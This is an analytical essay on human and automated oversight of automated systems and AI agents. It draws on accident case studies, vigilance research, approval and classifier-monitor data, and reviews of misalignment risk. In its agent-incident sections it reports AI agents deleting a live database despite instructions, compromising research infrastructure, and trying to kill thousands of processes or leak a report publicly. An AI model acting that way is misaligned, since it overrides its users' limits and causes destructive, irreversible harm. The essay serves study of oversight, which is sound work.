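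Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so that claim is too strong as a general rule. For example, a passenger who could never have planned a route can still see that it leads into a lake. But the claim does hold when the only way to check a decision is to make it again, because the overseer is then no better placed to make it than the people the machine replaced.

### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

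During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people look at a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, and press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Their performance dropped within the first half hour. Bainbridge concludes from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than half an hour if very little happens. It would be fairer to say that people watch less reliably after that time, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the double jumps. Bainbridge's solution is to use an automatic alarm instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.

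Mackworth's signals vanished at once, but many overseers, such as radiologists reading mammograms, can examine their material for as long as they like. The targets are still very rare, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether rarity alone makes people miss things. Volunteers searching simulated baggage images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

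Suppose the reviewers of an AI system missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers, and the system improved from 50 errors per 100 outputs to one. The errors they missed would fall from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 outputs, so a fifty-fold improvement in the system would reduce the errors that reach the public only about twelve-fold. Reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors than a trial with many errors would suggest.

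Two explanations for these misses point to different remedies. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the more established one. When targets are rare, people can still tell them from other things about as well, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. They also have a threshold for giving up a search. Demanding more evidence is sensible because it avoids many false alarms, but it is dangerous if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. If they are right, shorter shifts should help more than reminders that errors exist.

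Feedback also affects whether people miss rare events. Caruso and colleagues describe a study in which people missed a larger share of road hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they were told after each trial whether they had been right. Each confirmation that there was no hazard probably taught them to expect none. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broaden their idea of a target as real ones become scarce. The tendency to miss rare events is therefore common but not inevitable, and it depends partly on what overseers learn about the accuracy of their past judgments.

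### An inattentive monitor: the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

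The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions after each change, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking in case the alarm was false or the operator wanted to take control. A warning sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact.

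The operator looked down toward where she had put her phone six seconds before impact, and looked up about one second before. Her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also called it "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year, even though supervisors seldom looked at the recordings from the cameras inside the cars.

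Uber had also removed other protections. It disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the vehicle, because its own radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its braking system avoided the collision in 17. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars but left one person to handle the emergencies that its software could not.

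### Warnings that nobody believed: the Therac-25

The operator in Tempe failed to notice the danger, but people can also see a warning and draw the wrong conclusion. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. According to *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

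In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip, and quickly corrected it. Because of a software fault, a fast correction could leave the machine set up partly for one kind of beam and partly for the other. When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The screen showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested, so she pressed the key to proceed.

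The patient was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key, and he felt another shock. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. Simulations later suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, while a typical treatment is around 200. He died of complications five months after the accident.

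Operators routinely pressed the key. The machine produced so many messages that an operator involved in one of the overdoses testified she had become insensitive to them. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. When almost every warning is harmless, ignoring one is almost always the right decision, and nothing about Malfunction 54 set it apart from the rest.

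AECL had better information but did worse. After a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, suffered an overdose in July 1985, the company modified a switch. It claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it was not certain what had caused the accident. In early 1986 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported another suspicious injury. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL replied that no malfunction could have produced the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had ruled out an overdose.

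The same thing happened after the first Tyler accident. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital resumed treatment on 7 April, and four days later the machine fatally injured a second man. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the message at will. They found that it depended on typing speed, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

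The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same software fault, but it only blew fuses because separate electrical circuits stopped the beam from turning on. Those circuits protected patients for years without anyone needing to know the fault existed.

### Deciding whether to overrule the machine

AECL's engineers trusted their own product, but people also defer to machines they have no stake in. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automatic system's output instead of checking it oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable, and others had only the instruments.

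When the aid failed to point out an event, the people using it were more likely to miss the event than those who had no aid. Some also followed its advice when it contradicted both their training and instruments they knew to be accurate. The experiment shows that adding a good but fallible warning system can make people worse at catching what the system misses. Because the volunteers were students, it doesn't show how often experienced pilots would make these errors.

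People can also overrule a machine that is right. Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. A reviewer catches 60 of its 100 errors but also overturns 90 of its correct answers. That leaves 130 errors, 30 more than the system would have made alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pools the results of many published experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. They usually did better than people without AI, but often no better than the AI by itself. The combination tended to do worse than the better partner in decision tasks, and did better when the job was to create something, such as a text. It also tended to beat both partners when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

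This is a problem for oversight, because organisations are most likely to automate decisions that the AI already makes better than people. But improving average accuracy isn't the only reason to have an overseer. If the 60 errors that the reviewer catches include the few that could kill someone, catching them may justify the 90 needless corrections. Most experiments of this kind count every error equally, so they provide little evidence about whether people catch the worst ones.

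### A fault that staff could not find in time: Knight Capital

People who notice a problem can still run out of time to stop it. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock market. The firm bought and sold shares it did not want for about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

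A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's request was filled, but Knight had moved the part that kept count in 2005 and had not retested the rest. On the morning of 1 August, the server therefore sent millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders.

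Knight had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the old function by name. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Almost as soon as trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

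Knight's staff could have limited the loss by disconnecting the system from the market, even without understanding the fault. The firm had given them no clear guidance on when to do that. Disconnecting a broker during trading hours is expensive and embarrassing, and people who think they are close to a solution will want a few more minutes. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the episode.

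### Whether people lose the skills they stop using

Bainbridge's prediction that operators will lose their skills is hard to test, because someone has to take the automation away and measure how well the operators perform without it. The best-known recent attempt was in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

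Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

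That would be a worrying loss after only three months, but the study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods or something else may have changed. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

A later, larger study found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

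| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. The less experienced ones improved while they had the tool, and after they lost it their results were not significantly different from their starting results. The Norwegian trial was not randomised either, and it used a different measure, so it doesn't refute the Polish result, but it does make a large and general loss of skill less likely. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better later performance among doctors who trained with AI, though they followed only six.

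These studies test Bainbridge's prediction only indirectly. A doctor with an AI tool still steers the camera and examines the bowel, and so keeps practising, whereas the operators Bainbridge described had stopped doing the job altogether. The colonoscopy evidence is therefore most relevant to AI that assists people, and may understate the risk from AI that does the job while a person only watches.

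### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that many laws require people to oversee algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they can't. He thinks these laws also legitimise bad systems. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a human will review its decisions, which makes it harder for critics to object. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the reviewer.

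Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should have a chance to review the case. On this view, a person who nominally approves each decision should not count as a safeguard until someone has tested whether that person catches errors.

Defenders of oversight can answer that many overseers fail because of their working conditions. The Therac-25 operators had meaningless error codes, and Knight's staff had a screen without limits or alarms. The improvements Bainbridge herself suggests include having operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. She also suggests designing automatic systems to fail obviously and to make decisions at a pace and by methods that people can follow, even where this is less efficient.

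Experiments on rare targets give this reply some support. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection rose only when they mixed in short bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. This change also led to more false alarms. Later work has found that motivation helps, as does falsely telling searchers that they have missed targets.

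It is less clear how well such methods would work outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images was no better than having two people screen every image. Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors only in the material reviewers see would not make the system itself less reliable, but reviewers would still spend part of their time on fake problems.

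The larger obstacle to good oversight is probably its cost. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also allowed its software to brake in emergencies and kept Volvo's braking system on. When testing resumed, Uber limited it to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45. These changes make a repeat of the crash much less likely, but they also give up much of the speed and labour savings that automation was meant to provide. Companies under competitive pressure will be tempted to keep the overseer but drop the conditions that make oversight work, as Green fears.

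### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most prominent law requiring human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

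The article covers all four steps. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

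These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the law firm Garrigues, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 meets some of Green's objections because it makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, rather than only requiring a person in the loop. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could comply without knowing what share of serious errors its reviewers catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Uber's operators trained for at least three weeks, including practice with dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians.

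A stop button also depends on someone knowing when to press it. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but no rule for when to disconnect, and the operator in Tempe had a fifth of a second after the alarm. Crews watching for nuclear attack have minutes to judge a warning, and people supervising AI agents may have to judge thousands of actions already complete.

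## Supervising AI agents that act faster and more often than people can check

A supervisor who catches 90 percent of errors may be good enough for one person's work but far too weak for an AI system that makes many more decisions. Suppose a person makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong. The supervisor catches nine of the ten mistakes and misses one. If an AI system makes a million decisions a day and gets 0.1 percent of them wrong, it makes 1,000 mistakes. A supervisor with the same catch rate misses 100 of them, even though the system's error rate is one-tenth of the person's.

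The number of errors that get through is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of decisions a system makes, *e* is the share it gets wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors its overseers catch. To reduce the AI's uncaught errors from 100 to one, the overseers would have to catch 99.9 percent of its errors, or its makers would have to cut its error rate to one in 100,000, a thousandth of the person's.

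Assuming the same catch rate for both overstates how much the AI's overseers would catch. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each decision can check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so checking a million in a day would take about 347 reviewers. If a company hires only one, who checks a random sample, almost every decision goes through unchecked.

| Who decides | Decisions a day | Errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
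|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, all work checked | 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| AI, all work checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| AI, one reviewer taking samples | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.26% | 997 |

The comparison makes the AI look worse than it is if the AI only takes over work that people already do. A thousand people making the same million decisions would let 1,000 mistakes through, so replacing them with the AI would remove nine tenths of the harm. The added harm comes from decisions that nobody would have made without the AI, and people tend to have more decisions made when each one costs less.

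Sampling also works better than the table suggests when a system keeps making the same mistake. The lone reviewer has about a 93 percent chance of catching at least one of the 1,000 errors on the first day. If they all have the same cause, engineers can then correct every copy of the system at once, which a manager can't do with a thousand employees. But if the system makes one disastrous decision in a million, the reviewer has only about a 0.26 percent chance of catching it.

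So a system can be better than humans at preventing errors and still let more of them through. The error-prevention premise also fails for a system that only equals humans, since an AI with the person's 1 percent error rate would let 1,000 mistakes through every day. The premise concerns reliability per decision, but the damage depends on the total number of mistakes. Most would be trivial, but if one uncaught mistake in 100,000 is grave, the person makes a grave one about every 274 years, and the more reliable AI makes one every 1,000 days.

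### What people approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The traditional safeguard is a prompt for the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they object when a question seems worth their time.

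An experiment gives a better idea of how reliably users block dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

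The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they lost nothing if a file was deleted, and people are probably more careful with their own projects. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish an unflattering result about manual approval, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the result fits the older research on rare targets, and a catch rate several times higher would still be poor.

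Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the approval prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

### How long agents work alone

Approving each action also requires a person to be present. In the longest-running Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more.

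Those are extreme cases. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* likewise found that the average session is very short and that only 0.1 percent of agents run for more than an hour. But people supervised more than 80 percent of the long-running turns only lightly, and the lightly supervised agents produced the most code during long tasks.

Experienced users in Anthropic's study were more likely than beginners to let the agent run without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. This may be a sensible way to supervise, because someone who watches the overall direction and steps in when it looks wrong can pay attention to what matters instead of approving hundreds of harmless requests. However, the person usually sees an action only after the agent has taken it. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 540 actions in 45 minutes, and an overseer who returns at the end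 can undo only the reversible ones.

Overseers must also divide their attention among several agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June total agent running time had been less than total human working time. At the mid-August ratio, a researcher who spent the whole day reviewing agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work, and one who spent two hours a day on it would have about five minutes.

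Over the six months to July, OpenAI's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They were contributing to the results as well as approving them, so they still got some of the practice that Bainbridge's operators had lost.

### How much AI-written code people review

AI agents do more work in software than in any other field, and programmers have long read each other's code before using it. Google's developers also review code generated by AI, which makes up 75 percent of the company's new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The share was 25 percent in October 2024.

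AI has sped up writing code more than reviewing it. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes spending days on a feature with AI and producing an enormous set of changes for colleagues to check. The bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If total review time stayed the same, each line would get an eighth as much of it. Reviewers can avoid this by spending more hours on review or handing part of it to AI. In practice, reviewing everything may mean skimming much of it.

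In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that humans remain involved even where AI has taken over some components.

The 88 percent figure is good evidence that AI does not yet develop itself while people only watch. It is less reassuring about oversight, because someone can steer an agent toward a goal without reading the code it writes, and the figure doesn't measure how many errors the steering prevents. About 12 percent of changes also needed no such steering.

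### Accidents with agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. By his public account, he read in the agent's messages that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate the databases agents use during development from live ones.

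A second case shows how people can disagree about whether an agent was at fault. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed a human error in setting up access, which gave an engineer broader permissions than intended and let the change go ahead without the usual approval by a second person. The company also said the interruption affected only a tool customers use to track their costs, in one region of China.

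Few engineers would delete a working environment to fix a problem in it. The agent's permissions would have mattered less if it had been as unlikely to do so, although Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same thing. The damage stayed small because the agent could reach only a small part of Amazon's systems. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems.

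The most serious of these incidents happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure. OpenAI discovered the compromise and on 20 July temporarily shut down the service that runs the isolated environments it uses for training. It later restored the service with significant extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. There is no indication in OpenAI's account that a person foresaw the compromise and prevented it.

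On 7 August, OpenAI put further restrictions on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. The restrictions made researchers move their work to models that OpenAI considered less dangerous, which was presumably the aim, but they hardly reduced the total activity that somebody had to oversee.

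An automatic check, rather than a person, stopped several accidents inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors during training jobs. The check flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt, which would have leaked the report, and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

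In both cases, Claude was trying to finish a task and chose a method with consequences its user would never have accepted. It doesn't seem to have been trying to cause harm. A company promoting its own check will choose examples where the check worked, so these near misses don't show how often it fails.

### How well AI can check AI

In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate classifier automatically checks Claude's actions for any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval.

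The classifier blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. It did far better than the testers, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. It removes the two main weaknesses of human approval because a machine doesn't get bored and can check every action as fast as the agent takes it.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison was not randomized, so the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

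The developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that it still lets through 11 percent of dangerous actions. Anthropic agrees that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In the experiment, people missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. A greater volume of work could cancel that gain, but Anthropic says that business customers using auto mode submit only about 25 percent more sets of code changes. On these figures, the check is still well worth having.

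A natural next step is to add a second check. If two checks each miss 11 percent of errors and their misses are independent, about 1.2 percent of errors get past both. If the second check catches half of what the first misses, 5.5 percent get through, and if both miss the same errors, the figure stays at 11 percent.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of whether a human and an AI tend to miss the same commands. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or about 15 percent, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5 percent. Adding the human check to the AI check therefore reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and AI, though six is a small number to draw conclusions from.

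Two AI models may have much more in common than a model and a person. Developers train them on overlapping text, often with similar methods, and sometimes use one model's output to train another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

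Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different designs. Using a competitor's model as the checker therefore helps less than it seems to, and may help less still as models improve. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing an agent's actions, so the 60 percent figure doesn't carry over directly, but the general pattern probably does.

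Shashwat Goel and colleagues described a related problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' capability, so a reviewer of this kind is most lenient toward errors it would have made itself.

Part of this is avoidable if the checker has information that the agent lacks, or looks for different things. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a destination for code was public. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement didn't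 come only from memorising the test attacks.

Other safeguards don't depend on judging the agent's actions. A backup restored Lemkin's data regardless of what the agent had said about it, and an agent without permission to delete a system can't delete it by mistake. Like the electrical circuits on the Therac-20, these measures protect against faults that nobody has identified. They are less useful when the agent needs broad permissions to do its job, or when it does something a backup can't reverse.

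Automatic checks can also fail, and people have to notice when they do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, notes that for eleven months Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers. When a check silently stops covering something, it raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working check when nothing is wrong.

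### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to show that the company's safeguards, together with what it knows about its models, are enough to prevent a catastrophe. One section assesses the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this assessment as the most formal of the report's three.

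Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also judges that the expected harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about is low, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without the company knowing. It bases the second judgement partly on experience with earlier models, the results of deliberately bad training, and tests of the current models' behaviour.

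The safeguards are a further layer of protection. Some, such as human code review and blocking classifiers, act before an agent's work can do damage. Others monitor the record afterwards, which helps mainly with harm that people can still reverse. Anthropic thinks this layer would likely prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment. It claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.

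METR, which also produces the time-horizon estimates, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the catastrophic risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

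Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

How long a low risk estimate holds depends on the reason for it. If the risk were low because overseers reliably caught dangerous errors, it could stay low as models improved, provided the overseers kept up. But if it is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they become more capable unless something else improves. The review therefore gives some support to the error-prevention premise for the models of mid-2026, but not for their successors.

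METR has since found signs that this protection is weakening. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, the work that produces the next generation of agents.

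## How one failure spreads through connected systems

An uncaught mistake in one system can make another system fail, which can make more systems fail in turn. Engineers call this a cascading failure. Where cascades are possible, the harm depends on how far each mistake spreads as well as on how many mistakes people miss.

### The average number of further failures

Researchers who study blackouts often describe the spread with one number, the average propagation, written λ (lambda). It is the mean number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, use it in a branching model. A first failure causes λ others on average, those cause λ² between them, the next stage has λ³, and so on. If λ is below 1, each stage tends to be smaller than the one before, and the expected total, counting the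 first failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

If each failure causes an average of λ further failures, the average cascade totals 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Small changes in λ matter most when it is close to 1. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 makes the average cascade about 6 percent larger, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

The average cascade size is a poor guide to what usually happens, because a few enormous cascades pull it up. Suppose the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for independent chance events. With a mean λ of 0.99, more than half of all cascades stop after one or two failures, and only about 7 percent reach the average size of 100.

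Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. When λ is 1, the chance of a cascade with *r* failures is roughly proportional to *r* to the power −1.5, so a cascade of at least 10,000 failures is about a tenth as likely as one of at least 100. When λ is 0.5, fewer than one cascade in ten billion reaches 100 failures.

When λ is above 1, each stage of failures tends to be larger than the last, and a cascade may continue until few components are left to fail. With λ at 1.1, about 82 percent of cascades still die out early by chance, and the other 18 percent keep growing. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the result as two separate peaks, one for small cascades and one for cascades that break up the whole network.

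### Error rates and connections

A system that makes one error a year and has a λ of 0.99 would average 100 failures a year, while one that makes ten errors a year and has a λ of 0.5 would average only 20.

| Initial errors a year | λ | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 |

The error-prevention premise is about the first column. A system can make far fewer errors than people do and still cause more failures, if its errors travel further. (These are counts of failures, not of harm. A hundred trivial failures may matter less than one grave one.)

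A defender of the premise could fairly answer that a system good at preventing errors would also refuse to pass on errors it receives. The model can account for this. If each output goes to *k* users, and each user catches a share *c* of the errors that reach it, then λ = *k*(1 − *c*). Users who catch 90 percent of errors give a λ of 0.5 if each output has five users, 1 if it has ten, and 2 if it has twenty. With twenty users, each would have to catch 97.5 percent to bring λ back down to 0.5. The parts of a system therefore need to be more careful when they have more connections, and human-level care may be enough in a sparsely connected network but far too little in a densely connected one.

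### Four ways for failures to spread

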